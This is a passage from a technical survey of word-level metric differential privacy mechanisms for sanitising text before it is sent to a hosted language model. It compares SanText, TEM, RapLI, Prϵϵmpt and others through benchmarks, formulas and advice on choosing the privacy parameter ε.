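and otherwise outputs the second nearest. The setting t runs from 0, which gives MADLIB, to 1, which always gives the second nearest. In the earlier example, where noise moved "doctor" to a point 0.67 from "nurse" and 0.89 from "surgeon", t = 0.5 gives "nurse" a 57% chance and "surgeon" 43%. In 300 dimensions the noise is so long that d₁ and d₂ are almost equal, and the choice is close to the toss of a coin that lands on the nearest word with probability 1 − t.

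An observer who knows the rule can work backwards from the second-nearest word, so t = 1 isn't the most private setting. On a list of positive and negative words from product reviews, Xu and colleagues found that privacy improved as t rose to 0.75 but not beyond. Raising t also distorts meaning even when the noise is very small. At ε = 100, about 2% of words switched between positive and negative at t = 0.25, and about 10% did at t = 1. They also tried more distant neighbours and found some benefit from the third, but little beyond it.

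The published algorithm mistakenly excludes the word the user wrote from the two candidates, so "doctor" can never come out as "doctor". A provider that sees "doctor" could then rule it out as the original word, which no finite ε allows. The privacy proof keeps the original word among the candidates, so programmers should follow the proof.

### The truncated Gumbel mechanism

In crowded parts of the embedding space, words with related and unrelated meanings lie at similar distances, so noise strong enough to change a word can easily carry it past its synonyms. Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations*, responded by limiting the number of candidate replacements. They wanted both privacy and varied training examples that would make classifiers harder to fool.

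For each word, the program draws a random number k from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, or 10.7 for a vocabulary of 42,662 words. The candidates are the original word and its k − 1 nearest neighbours. The program adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to each candidate's distance and outputs the word with the smallest total. If k is zero, as it is about once in 42,662 draws, every word in the vocabulary becomes a candidate. Without that rule, the program could never output distant words and the guarantee would fail, as it does between CusText's groups.

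The guarantee for distant words therefore depends on a very rare event, which makes it weak. Meisenbacher, Nandakumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Word-Level Metric Differential Privacy*, give the full formula for the scale of the Gumbel noise. It produces a positive number only if ε times the distance between the two closest words in the vocabulary, Δ₀, is large enough:

$$\varepsilon\,\Delta_0>5+2\ln|W|$$

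Here |W| is the number of words. With 42,662 words, the right-hand side is 26.3, so even for the two most similar words, the limit on the ratio of probabilities is above e^26.3, or about 270 billion. If the formula is right as printed, the formal guarantee gives practically no protection, and any real protection comes from a typical draw choosing among a dozen or so words.

### TEM

Carvalho and colleagues designed TEM, the truncated exponential mechanism, to work with any distance measure and to account for how crowded the embedding space is around each word. They also intended it to allow embeddings trained on sensitive data. Like SanText, TEM selects a word directly.

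TEM considers separately each word within a chosen radius γ of the original and treats all the remaining words as a single extra candidate. If it draws that candidate, it picks one of the remaining words at random. Working through the scores that TEM assigns gives a simple rule for the probability of any word v:

$$\Pr[M(w)=v]\;\propto\;e^{-\varepsilon\min(d(w,v),\,\gamma)/2}$$

This method uses SanText's formula but reduces every distance above a radius γ to γ. In the four-word example with ε = 2, a radius of 1 changes the probabilities from 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 to 0.48, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.17. The program calculates less because it needs exact distances only inside the radius, but distant words become more likely than under SanText. With a small radius and a large vocabulary, the distant words together can easily take up most of the probability.

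### A benchmark of seven mechanisms

The papers behind these mechanisms used different data, values of ε and measures of privacy. Meisenbacher and colleagues ran seven of them under the same conditions. The seventh, SynTF, is an older method that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. They did not include CusText.

Meisenbacher and colleagues tested the mechanisms by having a classifier sort IMDb film reviews into positive and negative, and AG News articles into four topics. They used GloVe vectors with 50, 100 and 300 dimensions and set ε to 1, 5 and 10, which made 126 combinations of mechanism, task, dimension and ε. For each combination, they sanitised the training and test texts with the same mechanism and trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text one word at a time.

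To measure privacy, they ran 25 random words from each dataset through each mechanism 100 times. They counted how often a word stayed the same and how many different outputs it produced. They also measured the share of words in the texts that changed, how similar the sanitised text was in meaning to the original, and how many of the 1,000 rarest words were still present. Finally, they combined everything into one score:

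$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\frac{100\times\text{accuracy}}{\text{accuracy on original text}}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{average of the five privacy measures}$$

Each privacy measure runs from 0 to 100, and α sets how much accuracy counts.

The table gives results for 300-dimensional vectors. The classifier scored 84.5% on the original IMDb reviews and 84.3% on the original AG News articles. The scores in the last two columns weight accuracy and privacy equally. Meisenbacher and colleagues' published equal-weight scores for AG News are listed from highest to lowest and do not match the mechanisms beside them, so the last column shows scores recalculated from the accuracy and privacy figures.

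| Mechanism | IMDb accuracy, ε = 1 | IMDb accuracy, ε = 10 | IMDb words changed, ε = 10 | IMDb score, ε = 10 | AG News score, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynTF | 76.0% | 76.2% | 77.5% | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| MADLIB | 50.9% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 76.9 | 82.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 52.0% | 67.9% | 88.5% | 74.6 | 85.9 |
| SanText | 71.2% | 69.4% | 59.2% | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Truncated Gumbel | 81.6% | 81.2% | 70.9% | 78.0 | 79.1 |
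| Vickrey | 53.7% | 69.2% | 92.7% | 78.3 | 88.1 |
| TEM | 50.3% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 59.4 | 58.7 |

SanText scores highest on IMDb and the Vickrey mechanism on AG News, but the ranking depends on the weights and the vector size. On IMDb, truncated Gumbel leads with 87.1 if accuracy counts for three quarters of the score. The Vickrey mechanism leads there with 82.0 if the weights are equal and the scores are averaged over the three vector sizes.

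The score is also questionable because it counts similarity of meaning as a privacy measure, so a mechanism that changes nothing gets about 20 points for privacy. TEM gets almost all of its privacy points at ε = 10 this way. The accuracy half has a similar problem, because a classifier that guesses on IMDb still gets about 60 points out of 100.

Three of the rows don't fit the mechanisms' own formulas:

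- SanText left about 14% of the 25 test words' draws unchanged at every ε from 1 to 10. According to its formula, that share should rise steeply, and Yue and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 51% to 84% between ε = 1 and ε = 3. Meisenbacher and colleagues put the flat result down to the mechanism's design, but an error in the implementation seems more likely.
- Truncated Gumbel also gave almost the same results at every ε. At ε = 1, its formula requires the two closest words to be more than 26 units apart, which is impossible with these vectors, so the program must have used some other noise scale.
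- TEM changed one word in a thousand at ε = 10. With the stated radius of 0.5 and the IMDb vocabulary, its formula would keep the original only about once in 3,500 draws. Keeping it 99.9% of the time needs a radius of at least 3.5.

This leaves MADLIB, Mahalanobis and Vickrey as the more informative comparison. On IMDb at ε = 10, MADLIB changed the fewest words and was the most accurate, while the other two lost 6 to 7 points. Mahalanobis and Vickrey differ in accuracy by 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with 2,000 test reviews. On AG News, the Vickrey mechanism changed 92.5% of the words, yet the classifier still reached 81.9% accuracy, only 2.4 points below its result on the original articles. The topic evidently survives these changes, which is useful for sorting articles but a problem for anyone who wants to hide the topic.

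Sample outputs help check the numbers. Meisenbacher and colleagues show a review whose author was "sorry", fell "asleep" and was "really bored". At ε = 10 and 300 dimensions, truncated Gumbel turned "sorry" into "ashamed" and one "asleep" into "sleep", the kind of replacement all these methods are meant to produce. MADLIB turned "sorry" into "cardiff". At ε = 1, SanText kept most of the review but turned "movie" into "granddaughter" and one "really" into "workhorse".

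### What the choice of an LSTM limits

Meisenbacher and colleagues chose an LSTM because it trains much faster than a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and because they wanted to compare mechanisms rather than maximise accuracy. The choice makes sense for 126 combinations, but the results may not hold for transformers.

The LSTM classifier receives each word as a GloVe vector, and the sanitisers also measure closeness with GloVe vectors, so a replacement that is close to the original for the sanitiser is also close for the classifier. A hosted language model has its own embeddings, in which the two words may be further apart. It also uses context much better than the LSTM, which could help it ignore an out-of-place word or lead it to misinterpret the surrounding text to fit that word.

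The LSTM also trained on thousands of texts sanitised by the same mechanism as the test texts, so it could learn which odd words tend to appear in positive reviews. If the medical practice sends one sanitised message to a hosted model and asks for a summary, that model has had no such training. A summary also requires details that aren't needed to sort texts into two or four classes. The benchmark gives little evidence about the effect of either difference.

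### Newer mechanisms and the older ones still in use

*CluSanT* (Awon, Lu and colleagues, 2025) falls between SanText and CusText. It groups possible substitutes into clusters, as CusText does, but also defines distances between the clusters, so the metric guarantee still covers words from different clusters. The mechanism's settings control how likely it is to draw a substitute from the same cluster.

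1-Diffractor addresses the problem of high dimensions more directly. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) describes it as arranging the words of an embedding model along a single line and adding noise only along that line. This makes drawing a replacement fast and avoids the very long noise vectors of MADLIB. The likely drawback is that a line can't preserve all the relationships between words in a 300-dimensional space, so some related words must end up far apart.

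Other recent methods change the noise or treat particular words differently. In *Private Language Models via Truncated Laplacian Mechanism*, Huang, Yang and colleagues propose a new noise distribution for word embeddings because, they argue, existing methods either perform poorly when privacy is strong or rely on weaker definitions of differential privacy. In *NERaseText*, Melo, Miranda and colleagues object to using the same privacy parameter for every word and use software that recognises names to help set it.

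Researchers still test the older mechanisms. In 2025, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues tested how well language models can reconstruct text sanitised with MADLIB, Mahalanobis, 1-Diffractor and SanText+, a variant of SanText that concentrates on the more sensitive words. They built on an earlier attack by Tong and colleagues, who had tested SanText and CusText. Neither study included the Vickrey mechanism, truncated Gumbel or TEM, so the benchmark's highest scorer on AG News has been tested less against modern attacks than MADLIB, the mechanism it was meant to improve on.

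## Deciding which words to change and how strongly

Small words such as "a" and "to" are needed for grammar but reveal little about the writer. A sanitiser that treats all words alike replaces them as readily as it replaces names and illnesses. Li and colleagues give the example of "I would like to eat a burger", which MADLIB's procedure turned into "It rogate calhoun to drive 25 pulitzer" at a moderate noise level. Changing "a" to "25" damaged the grammar and, unlike changing "burger", did nothing to hide what the person wanted to eat.

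Treating words alike also means that one noise level has to suit all of them. Suppose each word has a probability p of coming out unchanged, and a message contains h sensitive words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Privacy Preservation for LLM Inference*, calculate the chance that at least one sensitive word gets through as

$$1-(1-p)^h$$

With ten sensitive words, the chance that at least one stays unchanged is about 10% if each word has a 1% chance of staying unchanged, 40% if each has a 5% chance and 65% if each has a 10% chance. A user who wants to hide all ten must therefore accept that almost every word in the text will change.

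Leaving the harmless words unchanged avoids this problem, but the privacy guarantee no longer covers them. The provider can read them and use them to guess the replaced words, a risk that Chen and colleagues concede for their own method. Selective replacement can also reveal which words were changed, because an odd word stands out in an otherwise fluent sentence.

### SanText+ and CusText+

Yue and colleagues proposed SanText+ alongside SanText. SanText+ ranks the words in its vocabulary by how often they occur in a reference collection of texts, then treats the rarest 90% as sensitive and the most common 10% as harmless.

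A sensitive word goes through SanText as before, except that its replacement must also be a sensitive word. The program keeps a harmless word with probability 1 − p and otherwise replaces it with a sensitive word drawn by SanText's formula. Yue and colleagues set p to 0.3, so harmless words stay unchanged 70% of the time.

Because of the coin toss, a rare word in the output may have started as a common one. For any sensitive output v and any two inputs w and w′, the guarantee is

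$$\Pr[M(w)=v]\;\le\;\frac{1}{p}\,e^{\varepsilon d(w,w')}\,\Pr[M(w')=v]$$

With p = 0.3, this limit is 3.3 times looser than SanText's. A harmless word in the output has no protection, because the original word must have been the same.

CusText+ uses a simpler rule. It leaves every word on a standard stopword list unchanged and puts the rest through CusText. Chen and colleagues took the list from NLTK, a widely used language-processing toolkit. The list includes pronouns such as "she" and "his", so a patient's sex often stays readable.

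The table shows how often BERT classified film reviews correctly after training on text from each mechanism. Chen and colleagues rescaled SanText's ε, which made its noise much stronger than in the original tests.

| Mechanism | Tested by | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SanText | Yue and colleagues | 51.0% | 58.4% | 83.7% |
| SanText+ | Yue and colleagues | 78.0% | 79.4% | 85.2% |
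| SanText | Chen and colleagues | 50.1% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| SanText+ | Chen and colleagues | 72.1% | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| CusText | Chen and colleagues | 69.9% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| CusText+ | Chen and colleagues | 75.0% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, SanText did no better than guessing, so its replacements carried almost no information. SanText+ chooses replacements in the same way, yet it reached 72% to 75% accuracy. Nearly all of that accuracy must come from the words it left unchanged. In film reviews, these probably include "good", "bad" and "funny", which are common enough to count as harmless. SanText+ therefore does better at small ε because it protects less of the text.

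Frequency is also a poor guide to what a person wants to hide. Yue and colleagues point out that "breast cancer" would count as harmless in a collection of texts about breast-cancer patients, and they see this as an advantage over a fixed list. That is true if everybody already knows that all the patients have the disease. But if the medical practice counted frequencies in its own messages, "depression" and "diabetes" might also count as harmless, and the provider could then read which patients have which condition. It would be safer to count frequencies in a general collection, such as news articles.

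### Keeping the part of speech

Li and colleagues choose words by grammatical class, changing only nouns, verbs, pronouns and prepositions. Nouns and pronouns can identify people, verbs describe what people do, and prepositions can reveal a place or direction.

A program first labels each word with its class. For a word w in class C, it adds noise z to the embedding as MADLIB does, but searches for the nearest word only within C:

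$$\hat w=\arg\min_{v\in C}\;\lVert \varphi(v)-(\varphi(w)+z)\rVert$$

The published formula leaves out z, which the method clearly needs. If the language model splits a word into several tokens, the program uses the average of their embeddings.

In the burger sentence, "a" would now stay, "eat" could only become another verb, and "burger" could only become another noun. The result might be "You would like to drive a pulitzer", which is still nonsense but keeps the original grammatical structure. These restrictions raised accuracy in most but not all of Li and colleagues' experiments.

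The metric guarantee now holds only between words of the same class, since a noun in the output must have been a noun in the input. Adjectives and numbers are not protected, so "pregnant", "suicidal" and a patient's age would reach the provider. Li and colleagues still found that the rule resisted simulated attacks about as well as changing every word. However, they tested it on British customer reviews from Trustpilot, where adjectives mostly describe a product or service, while adjectives in a patient's writing are more likely to describe the patient.

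### Treating fixed phrases as one unit

Replacing words separately also breaks up phrases. "New York" might become "old York", which is wrong and still reveals the place. *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2024) treats frequent phrases of two or three words as single units with their own embeddings.

They find the phrases by comparing how often words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For two words x and y in a collection of N words, where c counts occurrences, the score is

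$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{N\,c(xy)}{c(x)\,c(y)}$$

They kept phrases that scored at least 2, which means the words occur together at least four times as often as chance predicts. This gave 3.02 million two-word phrases and 1.31 million three-word phrases from 2.5 million web texts. They then trained 300-dimensional embeddings for words and phrases together, so that MADLIB could run on them without modification.

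Grouping words into phrases leaves fewer units to perturb, so the program can give each unit a larger share of a fixed total ε. "I think, therefore I am" has six tokens, counting the comma, so if the total is 10, each token gets 1.67. Grouping "I think" and "I am" leaves four units, which get 2.5 each. The output can also differ in length from the input, because a phrase may be replaced by a single word or a word by a phrase. This partly answers Mattern and colleagues' objection that word-by-word replacement always reveals the length of the original text.

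Meisenbacher and colleagues found that grouping words into phrases made the sanitised text more useful, with comparable privacy. But grouping doesn't identify which phrases are sensitive, so a user would still need one of the other methods for that.

### DYNTEXT

Some recent methods adjust the protection separately for each token. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *DYNTEXT*, base the adjustment on how crowded the embedding space is around a token. They argue that tokens with few close neighbours are usually rare, often name a particular person or thing, and so need more protection. For each token, the program does the following:

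1. Count the tokens that lie within a fixed radius. The radius is the average distance from a token to its K-th nearest neighbour.
2. Add random noise to the count, so that the next steps don't give away exactly where the token lies.
3. Rescale the noisy count to a number F between 0, for the emptiest surroundings, and 1, for the most crowded.
4. Make a list of the k nearest tokens, including the original, where

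$$k=\max\bigl(1,\lfloor(1-F)K\rfloor\bigr)$$

5. Draw the replacement from this list, with closer tokens more likely, using the same kind of formula as CusText.

If K is 20, a token with F = 0.5 has ten candidates. A token in the most crowded surroundings has only itself as a candidate, so it never changes. That is reasonable for "the" but not for every word with close neighbours. Names of illnesses and common first names tend to cluster in embedding spaces, so DYNTEXT may give them short candidate lists.

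DYNTEXT's formal guarantee is also narrower than it looks. CusText's groups don't overlap, so all the words in a group share the same candidates, but in DYNTEXT each token has its own list, and even close neighbours can have different ones. If a replacement appears on the list for "doctor" but could never appear on the list for "nurse", seeing it rules out "nurse" as the original word, whatever the value of ε.

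Zhang and colleagues tested DYNTEXT by sanitising the beginning of a text and asking GPT-4 to continue it. On medical questions and answers from PubMedQA at ε = 1, the continuations scored 0.727 for coherence with DYNTEXT, 0.693 with CusText+, 0.595 with SanText+ and 0.352 with MADLIB, compared with 0.737 with the original text. At ε = 3, SanText+ nearly matched DYNTEXT, scoring 0.726 to DYNTEXT's 0.732. On a second measure, which compares generated text with human writing, DYNTEXT at ε = 3 scored higher than the original text, so small differences on that measure probably mean little.

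Zhang and colleagues also had BERT guess each original token from the sanitised words around it. On film reviews at ε = 1, BERT recovered 97% of tokens after SanText+, 40% after CusText+ and fewer than one in 10,000 after DYNTEXT. These figures are hard to trust. The rate for SanText+ is 0.97143 at all three values of ε, although a smaller ε adds more noise and should make guessing harder. That rate also equals 34 correct guesses out of 35, while DYNTEXT's rate requires more than 10,000 guesses. The methods may therefore not have been tested on the same words. Zhang and colleagues recommend human review before anyone relies on DYNTEXT for medical or legal text.

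### RapLI

Liu and colleagues' system, RapLI, tries to identify the sensitive words directly. It uses software that recognises names, dates and similar details to mark personal identifiers as high risk. Stopwords, punctuation and word fragments are low risk and stay unchanged. Everything else is medium risk. The user can then correct the labels, which is easier than choosing a value of ε. Someone asking for medical advice might mark "stomachache" as a word to keep.

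The program assigns each risk level a value of ε, with smaller values for riskier words. Words with a smaller ε also get a longer list of candidate replacements. For medium-risk words, the program then uses a CusText-style draw, which is more likely to pick candidates similar to the original word.

For high-risk words, RapLI reverses the scores, so the least similar candidate on the list becomes the most likely to be chosen. Liu and colleagues do this because the ordinary formula always favours the original word or a near-copy, such as its plural. With five candidates whose scores are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, reversing the scores at ε = 8 cuts the chance of keeping a name from 64% to 1.2%. At ε = 0.1, the chance is about 20% either way.

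Raising ε therefore makes a name less likely to remain in the text, the opposite of its usual effect. The formal guarantee still weakens as ε grows, because the draw becomes more predictable. In this example at ε = 8, the least similar candidate is drawn 64% of the time. A provider that knows the lists can look for names whose list ends with the word it received. The Vickrey mechanism has the same weakness when it always picks the second-nearest word.

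For two words with the same candidates but different privacy parameters, ε₁ and ε₂, the ratio of probabilities is at most e to the power (ε₁ + ε₂)/2. For whole messages, the guarantee applies only to pairs of texts whose low-risk words are identical.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, John, aged 45, has type 2 diabetes and takes metformin. RapLI changed the text to describe Donald, aged 34, who "was diagnosed with Gender 38 physiology and instituted phenformin". This hides the name and age well, but phenformin is another diabetes drug, so a provider could still work out the illness. Many countries withdrew phenformin because of a dangerous side effect, so a model giving medical advice might warn the patient about the wrong drug.

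Liu and colleagues report that RapLI protected personal identifiers 52% better on average than CusText+ across three English datasets. The gap was largest on a collection of documents full of such identifiers, where CusText+ leaked 72% of them even at ε = 0.1. Most of that leakage came from a software fault, so it doesn't prove that treating all words equally fails. The program split text only at spaces, so names with line breaks attached were missing from the vocabulary, and CusText+ leaves unknown words unchanged. Better splitting would remove much of the leak without any risk labels.

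The tests also provide little evidence of how well users would choose, because Liu and colleagues assigned the risk levels of medium-risk words at random. In the conversation-summary task, they changed only 30% of the medium-risk words to avoid distorting the text. RapLI adds only about 0.1 seconds on the user's side to a response that takes two or three seconds.

Melo and colleagues report that NERaseText, which also relies on name recognition, gives results comparable to those of a leading earlier system.

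### Prϵϵmpt

A random substitute for a credit card number is useless to a model that has to refer back to the card, and a random substitute for a salary makes any calculation that uses it wrong. *Prϵϵmpt*, a system that Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues presented in February 2026, handles the two cases differently. It finds sensitive items with name-recognition software and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

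For names, card numbers, phone numbers and other items where only the format matters, Prϵϵmpt uses format-preserving encryption. This uses a secret key to turn a valid item into another of the same form, so a 16-digit card number becomes a different 16-digit number. The user's device decrypts any such items in the model's answer, and needs to store only the key, not a table of substitutions. Under a given key, a name always gets the same substitute, which lets the model keep track of who is who but also lets the provider see that several prompts concern the same person.

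For ages, salaries and other numbers whose value matters, Prϵϵmpt uses metric differential privacy with the difference between two numbers as the distance. Nearby values are the most likely replacements, so $12,000 might become $11,500. If a prompt contains t such values, each gets ε/t. The user can tell the program that some values depend on each other. If a prompt gives an age, a year of birth and the age again, the program adds noise to the age once and calculates the year from the noisy age. This keeps the prompt consistent and avoids splitting ε three ways.

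Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also state a theorem for the whole system that bounds how well an attacker can tell two prompts apart. As printed, the bound is never below 1 and the quantity it bounds never exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The protection comes from the encryption and from the metric inequality for each value.

They tested the system on four kinds of task:

- **Translation.** Sentences with encrypted names translated almost as well as the originals. On a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, GPT-4o scored 0.278 from English to German, against 0.287 without sanitising.
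- **Looking up facts in a supplied text.** GPT-4 answered all 31 questions correctly. It got only 77% right when the substitutes had the wrong format, and 71% when they were random strings, so the format does matter.
- **Questions about stories.** With the characters' names encrypted, GPT-4o's answers had a similarity of 0.934 to its answers from the original text. Without decryption, the similarity fell to 0.523.
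- **Financial calculations.** The median error was 40% at ε = 0.1, 4% at ε = 1 and 2% at ε = 2. On the original numbers it was zero.

Encryption barely reduces accuracy because the user can reverse it, but nobody can remove the noise added to a number. An accountant who needs exact totals therefore can't use the part of the system that adds noise.

### Choosing by kind of text

If the medical practice wants to train a model to sort messages by urgency, SanText+ or CusText+ may be good enough, since a classifier can learn to handle odd words. *InferDPT* (2023) warns that neither works directly when the model has to write something, because even slight distortion of the prompt can make the answer incoherent. The part-of-speech rule and fixed phrases help with grammar, but the practice would have to protect numbers and adjectives separately.

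Prϵϵmpt suits invoices, forms and tables, because their sensitive items have recognisable formats. It also suits letters where only the people's identities are secret. If a letter also contains a diagnosis, RapLI is the better fit, provided somebody checks the labels. DYNTEXT has results only for continuing a text in one language, so there is little reason yet to choose it for summaries or translation.

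All of these methods depend on software that finds the sensitive words, and its quality varies a lot. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues trained a recogniser that scored a perfect 1.00 for English names on a measure that combines precision and recall. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model small enough to run locally, scored 0.84 for names and 0.24 for passwords. The recogniser's training and test examples came from the same dataset, so it would probably do worse on a patient's hurried message. If Prϵϵmpt misses a name, the provider receives it unchanged, whereas RapLI would normally treat the missed name as medium risk and still try to replace it.

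Even software that found every name would miss other sensitive information. Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 89% of the original information, because it makes only surface-level changes. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues exclude sensitive information that comes from context, such as signs of a mental illness. For example, a patient could write "I can't get out of bed and nothing seems worth doing" without using a name, number or medical term that software could find. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that language models can also infer original meanings from the clues that word-by-word replacement leaves behind.

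## Setting the noise level

After choosing a mechanism and the words to change, the user still has to choose ε. Published experiments offer little guidance, because a value of ε is meaningful only for a particular set of embeddings. Yue and colleagues used values from 1 to 3, Feyisetan and colleagues from 6 to 52, and Qu and colleagues from 50 to 175, yet Qu and colleagues' text at 50 was the most thoroughly scrambled of all.

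### The same ε in different embeddings

Asghar and colleagues ran MADLIB on two public sets of 300-dimensional word vectors, GloVe and Word2Vec. With GloVe, the output went from mostly unrelated words to mostly unchanged ones as ε rose from about 10 to 20. With Word2Vec, the same change happened between about 50 and 60. At ε = 30, MADLIB would therefore keep almost all of the original text if it used GloVe and almost none if it used Word2Vec.

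Suitable values of ε vary even more when the embeddings come from language models. In *Preempting Text Sanitization Utility in Resource-Constrained Privacy-Preserving LLM Interactions*, Carpentier, Asghar and colleagues (2024) sanitised news articles using token embeddings from two models, then asked several models to summarise them. With BART's 1,024-dimensional embeddings, the larger models' summaries had stopped improving by ε = 75, whereas with Llama 3's 4,096-dimensional embeddings, 99.9% of tokens still changed at ε = 250.

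Even within one family of embeddings, the number of dimensions affects how often a word stays unchanged at a given ε. In the film-review test of Meisenbacher and colleagues' benchmark, MADLIB at ε = 10 left a word unchanged in 74% of draws with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors, 52% with 100 dimensions and 28% with 300. The rate also depends on the mechanism. At ε = 5 and 300 dimensions, MADLIB left a word unchanged in 1% of draws, and the benchmark's version of TEM did so in 99%.

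One partial remedy is to scale every embedding to length 1. No two words can then be more than 2 units apart, so the guarantee for a single word is never weaker than a factor of e^(2ε). *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) uses this scaling and reports that attackers reconstructed little of the text even at ε = 75. But at ε = 75 that factor is about 10^65, so the formal guarantee can't explain why the attacks recovered so little.

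The same is true of BERT's embeddings. At ε = 50, the guarantee allows an output to be about 4 × 10³² times as likely under one token as under another token 1.5 units away. As in the comparison with SanText, the noise actually drawn protects much better than that. A rough formula for how strongly a typical noisy point favours the right word over another word at distance d is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2d^2}{2n}\right)$$

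where n is the number of dimensions. For BERT at ε = 50 and d = 1.5, this gives a factor of about 40, which is nowhere near enough to pick out one token among 30,000. At every value of ε that leaves readable text, then, the user is relying on how the noise typically behaves, and the guarantee contributes almost nothing.

Some researchers fix a total for the whole text instead. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (2026) stresses that comparing word-level methods is fair only if each gets the same total per document. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* divides a total B among a text's n tokens by setting ε = B/(nD), where D is the largest possible distance between two embeddings. It uses a total of 150 and embeddings of length 1, so D = 2 and each token of a 100-token message gets ε = 0.75. This works for comparing methods, but MADLIB at ε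 = 0.75 would turn the message into random words, and a longer message would get even more noise.

### Two statistics to use instead

Feyisetan and colleagues suggest running the mechanism and looking at what it does to each word. They define two statistics for a word w. The first is the probability that the word comes out unchanged:

$$N_w=\Pr[M(w)=w]$$

The second, S_w, is the number of different words that w can realistically become. Since MADLIB can in principle output any word, the definition ignores a small leftover probability δ and counts the smallest set of words that covers the rest:

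$$S_w=\min\{\,|S| : \Pr[M(w)\notin S]\le\delta\,\}$$

In the earlier four-word example, N_w for "doctor" is 0.56. With δ at 1%, S_w is 3 because "river" almost never comes up. A user wants N_w to be small and S_w to be large. Feyisetan and colleagues connect the two to the two extremes of Rényi entropy, a family of measures of uncertainty. One extreme counts the possible outcomes, and the other depends only on the most likely outcome.

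To estimate the statistics, a program sanitises the same word 1,000 times with fresh noise each time. The share of runs that return the original word estimates N_w, and the number of distinct outputs serves as S_w. The program runs on the user's device, so the repeated runs reveal nothing to the provider.

A thousand runs are plenty to estimate N_w. Qu and colleagues' figure of 14% for "emotions" at ε = 100 has a margin of error of about two percentage points. If a word never comes back unchanged in 1,000 runs, its true N_w is probably below 0.3%.

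The number of runs is often too small to measure S_w, the number of different words that w becomes, because S_w can't exceed the number of runs. "Emotions" became 825 different words in 1,000 runs, and hardly any replacement came up twice. If all the replacements had been equally likely, so few repeats would suggest about 10,000 possible words, a third of BERT's vocabulary. The true number would be even higher if some replacements were likelier than others. Meisenbacher and colleagues used 100 runs per word, so their S_w can't exceed 100 and isn't directly comparable with a count out of 1,000.

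Good values of N_w and S_w don't guarantee privacy, because each describes what happens to one input, whereas the provider infers the input from the output. If a mechanism always replaced "depression" with one of 500 words that no other input could produce, N_w would be zero and S_w would be 500, but anyone who knew the mechanism could recover the word every time. MADLIB avoids this extreme case because any input can produce any output, but the statistics are still best used to rule out values of ε that are obviously too high.

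### Worst case or average case

Every word has its own N_w and S_w, so the user has to decide which words to base the limit on. Feyisetan and colleagues recommend choosing ε so that even the least protected word in the vocabulary meets the requirement. With 50-dimensional GloVe vectors at ε = 5, they found that no word came back unchanged more than 500 times in 1,000, and every word produced at least 300 different outputs. They prefer this worst-case approach to averages because very different distributions can have the same average.

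Qu and colleagues did the same for BERT's tokens. At ε = 75, no token came back unchanged more than 500 times, and each produced at least 500 different outputs. They also offer an average-case method, which counts how many tokens stay the same in actual text. If at most half the tokens may stay the same, the worst-case method sets ε at 75. The average-case method allows about 113, judging by their results for film reviews, and so needs about two thirds as much noise.

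They argue that the worst case is too strict because a few tokens that are hard to change determine the setting for all the others, and they recommend choosing case by case. But their average counts a token each time it occurs, so "the" and "and" carry far more weight than a surname that occurs once, even though the surname is what the medical practice wants to hide. A sensible compromise is to apply the worst case to a list of words that need protection, such as names, illnesses and drugs, and ignore the hard-to-change tokens that nobody minds revealing.

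The requirement also needs to be stricter than one half. By the earlier calculation for ten sensitive words, even an N_w of 1% exposes at least one about 10% of the time. In BERT's embeddings, an N_w that low requires an ε of just under 50, a noise level that left nothing of Qu and colleagues' example sentence.

### Why such long noise leaves words unchanged

To measure the average case, Qu and colleagues added noise to every token in SST, the film-review sentences, and guessed that the original was the token nearest to the noisy point. MADLIB chooses its output by the same search, so the success rate is also the share of tokens it would leave unchanged. The attack is weak because it ignores the surrounding words, and stronger attacks recover more tokens. Success rates on a second dataset, of Quora question pairs, were within about one percentage point of those on SST where both are available.

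| ε | Spread of the noise in any one direction | Tokens recovered in SST | Recovery if all tokens lay 1.5 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.55 | 1.5% | 2% |
| 75 | 0.37 | 10.8% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 34.0% | 39% |
| 125 | 0.22 | 63.5% | 74% |
| 150 | 0.18 | 85.0% | 94% |
| 175 | 0.16 | 95.1% | 99% |

The bottom row shows the same puzzling result as MADLIB. The noise has an average length of 768/175, or about 4.4, and BERT's tokens lie less than 2 units apart on average, yet 95% of tokens stay unchanged. This is because the noise seldom moves a token even halfway towards any one neighbour.

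A noisy point can land far from the original word and still be closer to it than to a neighbour, because in high dimensions the noise is usually almost perpendicular to the line between the two words. In two dimensions, a random direction often lies close to that line. Asghar and colleagues show that in n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the noise and the line has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of only 1/√n, which is 0.036 for BERT, so the angle is usually within a couple of degrees of 90°. If the noise moves a word 4.4 units at exactly a right angle to the line, and the neighbour is 1.5 units from the original, then by Pythagoras' theorem the noisy point is √(4.4² + 1.5²), or about 4.6, units from the neighbour, slightly further than it is from the original.

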